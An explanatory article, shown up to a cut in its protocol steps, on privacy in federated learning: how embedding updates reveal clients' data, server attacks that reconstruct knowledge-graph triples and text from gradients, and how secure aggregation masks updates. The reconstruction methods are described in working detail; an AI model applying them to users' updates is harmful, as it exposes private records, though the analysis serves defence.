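# Secure aggregation and private set union as defences against embedding reconstruction in federated training

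## What does a client give away when it shares a model update?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays in many separate places. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 with phones in mind. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google has since used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri, and other groups have used it to train models on hospitals' medical records and banks' fraud data.

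A client computes its update from its own data, and someone who studies the update can often recover that data. The leak is clearest in models with an embedding table, a matrix with one row of numbers for each product, word or medical term the model covers. Two cryptographic protocols limit what the server receives. Secure aggregation gives it only the sum of the clients' updates. Private set union (PSU) gives it the combined list of items that clients hold, without revealing which client holds which item.

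Secure aggregation and private set union are both meant for systems in which clients send model updates, and Google recently moved its Android keyboard off such a system. Phones used to send gradients under secure aggregation, but now they upload the training data itself, encrypted, to server hardware that runs only publicly logged programs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey, had advised against sending raw examples to such hardware when clients could send it updates instead, because clients would lose more if the hardware's security failed.

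### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the procedure that most systems still build on. The server holds the current model, a long list of numbers $w_t$. It picks some clients at random and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$ then runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples: it works out how the model's error would change if each number moved a little, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. It ends up with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends that back. The server takes a weighted average,

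$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the chosen clients hold between them, and the next round starts from there. Some systems have the client send the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ instead. This changes nothing for privacy, since the server already has $w_t$ and can do the subtraction itself.

Without any cryptography, the server receives one number from each client for every model parameter in each round. It can usually also identify which client sent each update, although it doesn't need to. McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send updates through an anonymous network such as Tor.

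They argued that this arrangement protects privacy because an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. That is true, but the limit still allows an update to reveal all of the data. They acknowledged in a footnote that if a model's inputs mark only which words occur, the non-zero parts of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on updates, yet still describes updates as changes in weights that do not reflect personal information. That description is wrong for a model with an embedding table.

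### The embedding table

Neural networks work on numbers, so the model keeps a row of numbers for each item, such as a product or a word, and looks up row 4 whenever item 4 appears. Training adjusts the rows so that items that behave alike end up with similar ones.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (*Secure Federated Submodel Learning*, 2019) estimate that an embedding table for the roughly two billion goods on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, would take up about 134 GB, even with only 18 numbers per row. In the smaller recommendation model they tested, the embedding table made up 98.22% of all parameters, so an update to such a model is mostly an update to its embedding table.

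Take a shop with five items and a client who bought items 2 and 4. Suppose the model estimates how much the client wants item $i$ by multiplying the client's preference vector $p$, which stays on the device, with the item's row $q_i$, entry by entry, and adding up the products: $p \cdot q_i$. For a purchase the right answer is 1, so the error to reduce is $\tfrac12(1 - p\cdot q_i)^2$ for each item bought. One step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 then changes row $i$ by

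$$0.1\,(1 - p\cdot q_i)\,p.$$

Rows 1, 3 and 5 appear nowhere in the error. Nothing pushes on them, and their change is exactly zero. With $p = (0.5, 1.0)$ the numbers come out like this:

| Item | Row before training | Estimate | Change to the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | none | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | (0.04, 0.08) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.1) | none | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.5 | (0.025, 0.05) |
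| 5 | (0.1, 0.5) | none | (0, 0) |

A server that receives the last column can see what the client bought just by finding the rows that are not zero.

Real tables have a far larger share of zero rows than this one. *SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90% of users in a film-rating dataset with 27,278 items had rated 300 or fewer, so at least 98% of the rows would stay at zero for those users. Compression does not prevent the leak. *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (2026) deals with a recommender whose rows are short binary codes, and an attacker can still read a user's whole history from the non-zero entries.

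The rows that change are those the client's training data uses, which can cover more than its purchases. At Alibaba, they include goods the app displayed to the client as well as goods the client clicked. Some training recipes also use random items as examples of what the client does not want, and the rows for those items change too. This makes the record of the client's activity somewhat less clear, but a list of what someone looked at is still private.

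### Which rows, and by how much

The last column of the table holds two separate pieces of information. One is the list of rows that changed, here {2, 4}, which Niu and colleagues call the client's index set. The other is the values, the numbers by which those rows changed.

The index set is the purchase history. The values add to it. In both changed rows the second number is twice the first, and the same holds for the client's preference vector (0.5, 1.0), because each change is a multiple of that vector. The server has thus learned the direction of a vector that never left the device. It can also see that row 2 moved further than row 4, which here means that the model expected the purchase of item 2 less. (Over many local steps the preference vector moves as well, and the match becomes approximate.)

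Private set union (PSU) protects the index set. Clients need a common list of rows before they can add up their updates, and PSU lets them build it without telling the server who contributed which rows. Secure aggregation protects the values. It can also protect the index set if every client sends an entry for every row on the common list, with zeros for the rows it does not hold, because the server sees only the sum and cannot tell which entries were zero.

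That condition is impractical for a phone when the table is large. A Taobao user whose history involves 100 goods needs only 100 rows of the table, and a phone cannot feasibly upload zeros for the other two billion. But if the client sends only its own 100 rows, it has to tell the server which rows they are. Much of the work on these protocols aims to avoid both the full upload and this disclosure.

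### Singleton rows

Secure aggregation protects a client's values in a row of an embedding table only if other clients update the same row, and often none do.

Niu and colleagues illustrate this with three clients. Alice holds item 2, and her training changes row 2 by (4, 5, 2, 9). Bob and Charlie do not hold the item, so they send (0, 0, 0, 0) for that row. The server receives the sum, (4, 5, 2, 9), which is exactly Alice's update, although the server cannot determine which of the three clients holds item 2. Row 2 is a singleton row, meaning that only one client in the round changed it. If Bob had also changed the row, by (1, −2, 0, 3), the server would have received (5, 3, 2, 12) and could not have separated the two updates.

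The server cannot tell from (4, 5, 2, 9) alone whether this is a singleton, since two or three updates could add up to the same numbers. It can tell if it also learns how many clients contributed to the row, and it usually needs that count to compute an average.

Clients reveal more when they save bandwidth by sending only their own rows. Bob and Charlie then send nothing for row 2, so the server learns Alice's values and knows that they are hers. For rounds of 100 clients in the Taobao data, Niu and colleagues put the probability that the update for a given row came from a single client at 86.7%. They expect the risk to be lower for keyboards, because users' vocabularies overlap far more than shoppers' purchases do.

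### Knowledge graphs

Much of the research on reconstructing data from embeddings concerns knowledge graphs, which are richer than shopping lists. *FedE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines a knowledge graph as a set of entities, a set of relations, and a set of triples $(h, r, t)$, each linking a head entity to a tail entity through a relation. A hospital's graph might contain the triples (patient 17, takes, metformin), (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes) and (patient 17, diagnosed with, type 2 diabetes). The patient, the drug and the disease are entities; "takes", "treats" and "diagnosed with" are relations. Such graphs are always incomplete, but a second hospital with triples about some of the same drugs and diseases could help fill the gaps. Federated training lets the two cooperate without exchanging triples.

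The model now has two embedding tables, one with a row for each entity and one with a row for each relation. TransE, a common scoring rule, scores a triple as $-\lVert h + r - t \rVert$, where $h$, $r$ and $t$ are the rows for its head, relation and tail. Training therefore moves the rows until head plus relation is close to tail. If the row for metformin is (1, 2) and the row for "treats" is (3, −1), the row for type 2 diabetes should end up near (4, 1).

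Someone who has the rows for metformin and type 2 diabetes can run the same arithmetic backwards, subtracting one from the other to get (3, −1) and looking for the relation with that row. The server could learn something about the client's tastes from the values in the shop example, but here it can learn how two entities are connected, which the hospital wanted to keep private.

In FedE, clients share entity embeddings but keep their triples and relation embeddings local. At the start, each client also sends the server its list of entities so that the server can align the embeddings. Chen and colleagues argued that this guaranteed privacy because other clients could not infer the triples. In *Efficient Federated Learning on Knowledge Graphs via Privacy-preserving Relation Embedding Aggregation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) objected that the server itself reads every client's entity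 list, which may contain customers' names, and can infer relations from the entity embeddings.

FedR instead shares the relation table and uses both private set union (PSU) and secure aggregation. The server collects the list of relations through PSU. Each client then sends the relation table, with zeros in the rows it does not hold, and a 0-or-1 flag for every row. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the totals. The flag totals are the counts the server needs for averaging, and a total of 1 means that only one client holds that relation.

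### Who might be looking

The risk of sharing a model update depends on who can see it and what they are willing to do. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes an honest-but-curious party, which can inspect every message it receives but cannot tamper with training, from a malicious party, which can do both. The server sees every client's messages in every round, while a client sees only what the server sends it in the rounds it joins.

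Most deployed systems assume an honest-but-curious server, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). The paper excludes malicious servers, partly on the grounds that clients can detect manipulation by inspecting the model they receive. Detection therefore depends on clients actually inspecting the model, which a keyboard app training overnight may well not do.

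*Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) describes a malicious server that can modify, replay or remove messages. The server also chooses who takes part in a round and can fill the round with fake clients.

Collusion means that the server and some of the clients pool what they know, and fake clients are an extreme form of it. If Bob and Charlie tell the server that they sent zeros for row 2, the server knows that (4, 5, 2, 9) came from Alice. No protocol that delivers an exact sum can prevent this, because colluders can subtract their own contributions. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) calls the case of a single honest client among colluders hardly realistic when clients are many and widely scattered. That seems fair for phones and an honest-but-curious server, but less so for a handful of hospitals or a server that invents its clients.

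The remaining adversary is a curious client. It receives the shared model each round, so it can subtract last round's model from this round's, then subtract its own update to get the combined update of everyone else. With two participants, this gives it the other participant's update. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) built their attacks on this subtraction in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*. Secure aggregation does not prevent it, because the client works from the finished model, which it needs for the next round anyway. Melis and colleagues also point out that "honest-but-curious" restricts the messages a party sends but not the data it trains on, so a client can train on data chosen to draw out other people's secrets and still count as honest.

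### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation and PSU restrict what anyone sees while the parties compute a result. They leave the result as it is, singleton rows included. Differential privacy (DP) is a limit on what the result itself can disclose, and algorithms achieve it by adding random noise. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

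$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Swapping a dataset for its neighbour changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is about 2.7. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ mean more privacy.

The protection that differential privacy gives depends on which datasets count as "neighbouring", a choice that the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, calls the *unit of privacy*. Two datasets may be neighbours because they differ in one record, or because one lacks all of a particular client's data. If a hospital holds thousands of triples, protection for a single record hides whether one triple was in the graph, but it may not hide that the hospital treats many diabetics. Protection for the whole client hides that too, but is much harder to achieve when there are few clients.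 Melis and colleagues knew of no mechanism that gave this protection and still produced an accurate model with few participants.

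## How can a server rebuild private data from embeddings?

In FedE, the server receives each client's table of entity embeddings before it averages the tables. Zhang and colleagues showed that a server can turn one of these tables back into a list of facts if a single client helps it. This server follows the protocol, so it is honest-but-curious with one colluding client, although Zhang and colleagues call it malicious.

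### The attack with one colluding client

Suppose hospital A colludes with the server and hospital B is the target. A gives the server both of its embedding tables with the names attached, so the server knows which row is "asthma" and which is "treats". From B, the server has only the entity rows that B sends during normal training.

The server first puts names to B's rows. It compares each of them with all of A's named rows by cosine similarity,

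$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. B's row gets the name of its closest match. This works because every client starts a round from the same averaged table. The two hospitals' rows for asthma begin the round identical and drift apart only during local training, which lasted three passes over the data in the experiments.

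The relations take one more step, because B never sends its relation rows. With TransE, the server recovers them by subtraction, $r = t - h$. Say it has identified two of B's rows as warfarin, (0.2, 0.5), and thrombosis, (0.9, 0.1). Then

$$r = (0.9,\ 0.1) - (0.2,\ 0.5) = (0.7,\ -0.4).$$

A's relation table has "treats" at (0.6, −0.4) and "may cause" at (−0.3, 0.8). The cosine with "treats" is 0.58 / (0.806 × 0.721) = 0.998, and with "may cause" it is −0.77. The server concludes that B's graph contains the triple (warfarin, treats, thrombosis). Real rows in these experiments have 128 numbers. Two unrelated vectors in 128 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a near-perfect match is much stronger evidence than in two dimensions.

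A's relation rows are useful against B, even though each hospital trains its own in private, because both hospitals fit their relation rows to almost the same entity rows. The vector for "treats" is therefore roughly the same at both. For scoring rules other than TransE, the server looks for the relation vector that gives the entity pair its highest score.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on FB15k-237, a standard benchmark that researchers extracted from Freebase, a database of general facts. It has 14,505 entities, 237 relations and about 310,000 triples. They divided the triples among three clients, made one of them the colluder, and gave the server 30%, 50% or all of the colluder's named rows. The two victims fared almost identically:

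| Share of the colluder's named rows | Entities recovered | Triples recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 6% |
| 50% | 48% | 20% |
| 100% | 97% | 74% |

The entity column tracks the share of entities leaked almost exactly, because the server can only name an entity whose name it has been given. Triples are harder to recover because the server needs the entities at both ends. If the two ends were independent, it would have both for about 8% of triples in the top row (0.29 squared), 23% in the middle row and 94% in the bottom row. The actual rates are lower because the server also has to get the relation right.

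### What the random split contributes

The 97% figure depends heavily on how the experiment divided the data. Zhang and colleagues split the triples among clients at random. An entity in FB15k-237 appears in about 43 triples on average, so a client with a random third of all triples will almost certainly have some that mention it. With five clients, each held 13,359 entities on average, or 92% of the total, and all 237 relations. Three clients would overlap even more. Zhang and colleagues write that the random split makes the clients' data heterogeneous, but in this benchmark it gave them nearly the same entities. A colluding client that has almost all of the victim's entities is about as useful to an attacker as a colluder can be.

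Hospitals divide facts differently. They share drugs and diseases, but patient 17 at hospital B appears in no other hospital's graph, so the colluding hospital A cannot supply a name for that row. The facts two hospitals share tend to be textbook medicine, which isn't secret, while the private facts involve entities A has never seen.

That is not reassuring for FedE as published, because the server has every client's entity list and doesn't rely on the colluder for names. The naming step matters only where clients replace names with codes. Otherwise the server already knows which row is patient 17 and needs the colluder only for relation rows such as "diagnosed with", which any hospital can supply. The experiment therefore overstates the danger in one respect and understates it in another.

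The triple rate also ignores false triples, since it measures only the share of the victim's true triples that the server recovered. The published algorithm gives each pair of entities the relation that matches best, with no cut-off below which a pair counts as unconnected. A client with 13,000 entities has about 170 million ordered pairs and, in this experiment, roughly 100,000 true triples. A server that ran the algorithm on every pair would recover 74% of the true triples, but nearly all of its output would be wrong. It would need a way to tell which pairs are connected.

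### Finding real relations without a colluder

*Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack built around that problem that needs no colluding client. The server tries only to determine whether a particular triple is in the victim's training data, which is called membership inference.

The server computes a candidate relation vector for every ordered pair of entities in the victim's entity table. With TransE, this takes $n^2 - n$ subtractions for $n$ entities. Most pairs are unrelated, so their vectors scatter, but training pushes the vectors of related pairs towards the embedding of their relation. If the hospital's graph links 40 drugs to the diseases they treat, the 40 differences all lie close to the row for "treats".

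The server groups the candidate vectors into twice as many clusters as there are relations and picks out the dense ones. If the vector for (warfarin, thrombosis) falls in a dense cluster, the server infers that some relation links the two, but it has not yet identified which one.

To infer which relation links two entities, the server consults an auxiliary graph, a separate set of facts from the same field. Hu and colleagues suggest that the server could take this graph from a public source such as Wikipedia or build it from common sense, since a patient is usually linked to a disease by "diagnosed with". The server finds a triple that joins the same kinds of entity and uses its relation. This requires little of the auxiliary graph, but the result is less certain when two relations join the same kinds of entity, as with drugs that treat a disease and drugs that cause it. If a client colludes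 with the server, the server can use that client's relation rows instead of an auxiliary graph.

Hu and colleagues measured success by F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the attacker's "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true triples to which the attacker answered "yes". F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

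so it is high only if both are high. The test used 1,000 triples, 500 of which were in the victim's training data. An attacker who says "yes" to 500 triples and is right about 450 of them has precision 0.9, recall 0.9 and F1 0.9.

| Dataset | TransE | RotatE |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| NELL-995 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

NELL-995 is a set of facts that a program collected from the web, and RotatE is a scoring rule in which the relation rotates the head onto the tail. An attacker who always answers "yes" gets precision 0.5, recall 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest gain and 0.90 a large one. The scores are the best that Hu and colleagues saw in any round they attacked. This probably overstates the attack's success only a little, because its success rose during early training and then levelled off, so a server that waited would get close to the best score anyway.

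The even mix of true and false triples matters more, because nearly all pairs in a real graph are unconnected. An attack that wrongly accepts one false pair in ten would produce millions of false facts if the server ran it on every pair. The attack suits a server that already suspects something about patient 17 and wants confirmation. On the other hand, Hu and colleagues divided the data in a way that favoured the attack less than a random split of triples would. They gave each client its own random subset of entities and removed triples so that clients had different facts about the entities they shared.

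The attack fails on two other common scoring rules, DistMult and ComplEx, because their relations do not form clusters. DistMult scores a triple by multiplying the three rows entry by entry and adding up the products, $\sum_i h_i r_i t_i$. With the relation row (1, 1), the pairs $h = (1, 0)$, $t = (1, 0)$ and $h = (0, 1)$, $t = (0, 1)$ both score 1, so they are equally good examples of the relation, but their entry-by-entry products are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Under TransE, every true pair for a relation must have about the same difference between tail and head, and the server exploits that regularity. ComplEx multiplies in the same way as DistMult, but with complex numbers. A hospital that picked DistMult would avoid this attack but would still be exposed to two attacks that Hu and colleagues built for curious clients, which work on all four scoring rules.

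Both server attacks start from entity rows, so FedR, which shares relation rows instead, removes most of what they work with.

### From a set of words to sentences

In a language model, each row of the embedding table stands for a token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a client trains the table, the non-zero rows of its gradient show which tokens appear in its text. For a medical note, this list reveals a good deal even without the word order. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a 2022 attack called FILM, which starts from the list and searches for a plausible order.

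Clients who adapt a large pretrained model usually freeze its embedding table, so they send no embedding gradient and the server has no non-zero rows to read. The attack in *DAGER* (2024) can still recover the words.

It uses the gradient of the first attention layer, the part of the model where tokens begin to influence one another. Stack the embedding rows of all the client's tokens into a matrix $Z$, with one row per token and $d$ columns. The layer multiplies $Z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $Q = ZW$. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error, the gradient that the client sends for $W$ is

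$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}.$$

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the client's token rows. The server does not know the weights, but it only needs to test, for each word in the vocabulary, whether that word's row could be part of such a sum.

Suppose a tiny model represents each word as a row of three numbers, where "cat" is (1, 0, 2), "sat" is (0, 1, 1) and "dog" is (2, 1, 0). The client trains on "cat sat", and two columns of its gradient are (2, −1, 3) and (1, 1, 3). In both columns, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. This also holds for "cat", "sat" and any mixture of them, but not for "dog", whose third number would have to be 5. The server therefore keeps "cat" and "sat" and rejects "dog". In the general form of this test, called the span check, the server measures the distance from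 a word's row to the space that the gradient columns span and accepts the word if the distance is almost zero.

The check works only if the client's batch contains fewer tokens than $d$. With three tokens in the tiny model, the columns would normally fill the whole three-dimensional space, so every word would pass. In real models $d$ is much larger (768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2), and a wrong word has practically no chance of passing by accident.

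GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token's row, so "cat" in second position and "cat" in fifth position have different rows. The server can test every word at every position to find which words appeared where, but it still can't tell which words belong to the same sentence. If the batch contains "the nurse called" and "a patient slept", the server finds that the first words are "the" and "a" and the second words are "nurse" and "patient", which leaves four possible two-word openings.

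The server can use the second attention layer to work out which words belong together. In models that read from left to right, the input to that layer at position 2 depends only on the first two words. The server can therefore run "the nurse" through the first block of the model, which it knows, and apply the span check to the result using the second layer's gradient. "The nurse" and "a patient" pass, while "the patient" and "a nurse" fail. The server then extends each surviving opening by one word and checks again until the sentences are complete.

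The usual score for the outcome is ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between the recovered text and the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. On short film reviews, *DAGER* reports:

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 ($d$ = 768) | LLaMA-2 ($d$ = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

The attack's accuracy on GPT-2 drops sharply between 32 and 64 reviews, where the number of tokens gets too close to the model's embedding dimension of 768. LLaMA-2 has a larger embedding dimension, so it stays well below its limit. Larger models leak more, which is a problem because models have been getting larger. Wherever the attack worked, ROUGE-2, which scores pairs of neighbouring words, was almost as high as ROUGE-1, so the server recovered sentences and not just vocabulary.

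Clients gain little protection by training for several steps before reporting to the server. When clients with 16 reviews each made ten passes over them in batches of four, the score was still 95.4. Models that read in both directions, such as BERT, resist reconstruction better. In these models, the second layer's input at each position depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences and cannot check the opening words separately. With eight film reviews, the score on BERT was 37.1.

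### Where text attacks stand in 2026

Clients rarely retrain a whole large model. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside them. The width of these matrices, called the rank, replaces $d$ as the limit on the span check. *DAGER* reports scores of 94 to 95 with a rank of 256. But *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives a typical rank of 1 to 64, and a batch of a few sentences easily has more tokens than that. The *MineGrad* attack has no such limit, but it needs a server that tampers with the model.

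Meerza and colleagues tried to recover more text with an honest-but-curious server. Their attack starts from dummy text and adjusts it until its gradient resembles the client's, while a penalty pulls the candidate words towards the space that the true gradient spans. It then chooses the word order by trying each word in each place and keeping the one whose gradient fits best. On four short sentences with a federated version of LoRA, it scored between 56 and 73 on three models, compared with 49 to 61 for DAGER. On eight clinical notes with a fully trained BERT, it scored 51 and DAGER scored 22. DAGER was still the better attack for one or two short sentences. These comparisons need some caution because Meerza and colleagues measured a score of 75 for DAGER on 32 film reviews with GPT-2, while DAGER's own paper reports 98.

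Adapters are another way to train fewer parameters. An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a frozen model, and some designs place one directly after the embedding table. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, noticed that this adapter takes the token rows as its input, so the server can use its gradient to test every word in the vocabulary and recover an unordered bag of words. The server then assembles sentences from these words, using the gradients of deeper adapters and discarding combinations that make no sense. The scores exceed 99 at batches of up to 128 sentences, on models including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Meerza and colleagues, attacking a different adapter scheme with a different method, got between 41 and 50 from four sentences. Sending fewer numbers evidently doesn't guarantee a smaller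 leak, and a lot depends on where in the model the trainable part sits.

The span check has a weakness that looked like a cheap defence. It is a pass-or-fail test against a tiny threshold, and a little noise in the gradient makes every true word fail. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, removed the threshold. Their server starts from a random vector, moves it step by step towards the spanned space in up to 15 layers at once, and only at the end looks up the nearest word. They tested this on Google's Gemma 3 model with passages of 16 tokens, adding random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the gradient:

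| Passages | Attack | No noise | $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 93.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | TIGER | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 8 | DAGER | 85.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | TIGER | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The model's accuracy on a question-answering test barely fell until $\sigma$ passed $10^{-2}$, so a client could add noise at any level in the table with almost no loss of accuracy. This noise gives a single passage little protection, but eight passages together are much safer at the higher levels. The noise gave no formal privacy guarantee, because differential privacy also requires a cap on each example's contribution.

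Rounding the gradients helps no more than adding noise does. When Kalikman and colleagues stored them in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, TIGER's score dropped from 99.1 to 94.5 on four passages and DAGER's dropped to zero. *DAGER* reports scores above 99 with 16-bit LLaMA models, so the choice of threshold and model probably explains part of that drop. TIGER needs 500 random starts of 3,000 steps each for every token, and the server has to know how many passages there are and how long each one is. On a model that reads in both directions, TIGER recovered 91% of a single passage without noise and 48% at the lowest noise level.

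All these text attacks assume that the server can see one client's update on its own. Meerza and colleagues state that they leave out secure aggregation, and Kalikman and colleagues list it among the defences they have not tested. Chen, Luo and colleagues assume that the server sees the victim's gradients in every round. Both attacks on knowledge graphs need the same access, because they start from a single client's entity table.

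Summing many clients' updates hides each individual update from the server and also undermines the span check. The summed gradient behaves like the gradient of one large batch, so the token count soon exceeds $d$ and every word in the vocabulary passes the check. A round with few clients and short texts can stay below that limit.

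## How does secure aggregation hide one client's update?

The server needs only totals to average the clients' updates. Each client can multiply its update by its number of training examples and append that number as an extra entry. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol that gives the server these totals without revealing any single client's update. Each client adds random numbers to its update, and the random numbers cancel when the server sums the results.

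### Rounding to whole numbers

The protocol works with whole numbers modulo some number $R$, where counting restarts at 0 after $R-1$, as on a clock. Updates consist of small decimals, so each client first has to convert them to whole numbers.

In a toy version with $R = 100$, three clients agree to clip every entry to the range −0.16 to 0.17 and encode it as the number of 0.01 steps above −0.16, which is a whole number from 0 to 33. An entry of −0.09 becomes 7. A zero entry, which a client has for any item it doesn't hold, becomes 16. Three such numbers add up to at most 99, so the total never wraps around and the server can undo the shift at the end.

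Real systems have more room before the total wraps around. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, divide the range into $2^{22}$ steps, about four million, and count modulo $2^{32}$, about four billion. Their largest test has 70 clients, whose total stays well below the modulus.

### Masks that cancel

Say clients 1, 2 and 3 hold 7, 12 and 5. Each pair shares a secret random number between 0 and 99, called a pairwise mask. The masks are 40 for clients 1 and 2, 85 for clients 1 and 3, and 31 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

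| Client | Entry | Pairwise masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | + 40 + 85 | 32 |
| 2 | 12 | − 40 + 31 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | − 85 − 31 | 89 |

The server adds 32, 3 and 89 and gets 124, which is 24 modulo 100. This equals the sum of the unmasked updates, 7 + 12 + 5, because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

The message 32 alone reveals nothing about client 1's entry, 7. The client's two masks add up to 25 modulo 100, but any total from 0 to 99 was equally likely, so 32 is equally consistent with every possible entry. The numbers have to wrap around because in ordinary arithmetic an unusually large message would suggest a large entry.

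A real update has thousands or millions of entries, and each entry needs a separate mask for every partner. Exchanging masks of that length would use too much bandwidth, so each pair of clients agrees on a short seed instead. Both clients feed the seed into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches it into a long list of numbers that look random to anyone without the seed.

The pair must also agree on the seed through the server, since phones generally cannot contact each other directly. They use Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which each client picks a secret number and publishes a public key computed from it. Suppose the public rule is to raise 2 to the power of the secret, modulo 11. Client 1 picks 3 and publishes $2^3 = 8$. Client 2 picks 4 and publishes $2^4 = 16$, which is 5 modulo 11. Client 1 then computes $5^3 = 125$ and client 2 computes $8^4 = 4096$, both equal to 4 modulo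 11. The server relayed 8 and 5 but does not have the shared 4. With numbers this small it could try every secret, so real systems use numbers that are hundreds of bits long.

### When a client disappears

Phones often lose their connection. If client 3 disconnects after agreeing on its masks but before sending its message, the server adds 32 and 3 and gets 35, although the two remaining entries add up to 19. The extra 16 comes from the uncancelled masks 85 and 31, which add up to 116, or 16 modulo 100.

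The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the masks they shared with client 3, but another client might vanish before answering, and the server would then have to ask the rest about that client too, and so on. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with Adi Shamir's secret sharing, in which a client splits a secret into $n$ shares so that any $t$ of them are enough to rebuild it, while $t-1$ reveal nothing.

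For $t = 2$, this takes only a straight line. Suppose the secret is 6, the line's height at position 0, and the client picks a random slope of 4. The shares are the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 14 and 18. Any two of these points determine the line and so reveal the secret. One point doesn't narrow the secret down, because a line can be drawn from it to any height at position 0. This is strictly true only if the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, as it is in practice. For a higher $t$, the client uses a curve with more bends instead.

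At the start, every client splits its Diffie–Hellman secret into shares and sends one to each other client. The server relays the shares but cannot read them because they are encrypted. If client 3 drops out, the server collects $t$ shares from the remaining clients, rebuilds client 3's secret, recomputes the masks 85 and 31, and corrects the total to 19.

### Why each client needs an individual mask

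Suppose client 3 was only slow. The server declares it missing and rebuilds its masks, and then client 3's message, 89, arrives. The server can now compute 89 + 85 + 31 = 205, which is 5 modulo 100, client 3's entry. This could happen to an honest server on a bad network, and a malicious server could do it to any client by declaring that client missing.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add an individual mask generated from its own seed, and split this seed into shares as well. If a client's message did not arrive, the other clients send shares of its Diffie–Hellman secret to help remove its pairwise masks; if it did arrive, they send shares of its seed to help remove its individual mask. An honest client never sends both kinds of share for the same client.

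Let the individual masks be 66, 23 and 58. The three messages change from 32, 3 and 89 to 98, 26 and 47.

| What happens | Messages the server adds | Masks it can remove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three messages arrive | 98, 26, 47 | individual: 66, 23, 58 | 24 |
| Client 3 vanishes | 98, 26 | individual: 66, 23; pairwise: 85, 31 | 19 |
| Client 3's message arrives after the server has declared it missing | 47 by itself | pairwise: 85, 31 | 63, which is 5 + 58 |

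In the last row, the server has 63 but cannot get the 58, because the other clients have already treated client 3 as missing.

For an update $x_u$ of client $u$, the message is

$$y_u = x_u + G(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} G(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v < u} G(s_{u,v}) \pmod R,$$

where $G$ is the pseudorandom generator, $b_u$ is the individual seed and $s_{u,v}$ is the seed that clients $u$ and $v$ share.

### The whole protocol

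The full protocol has five steps.

1. Each client sends the server two public keys, and the server passes them on to everyone. Clients use one key to agree on the pairwise seeds and the other to encrypt shares.
2. Each client splits its masking secret and its individual seed into shares and encrypts one of each for every other client. The server delivers them.
3. Each client sends its masked update.
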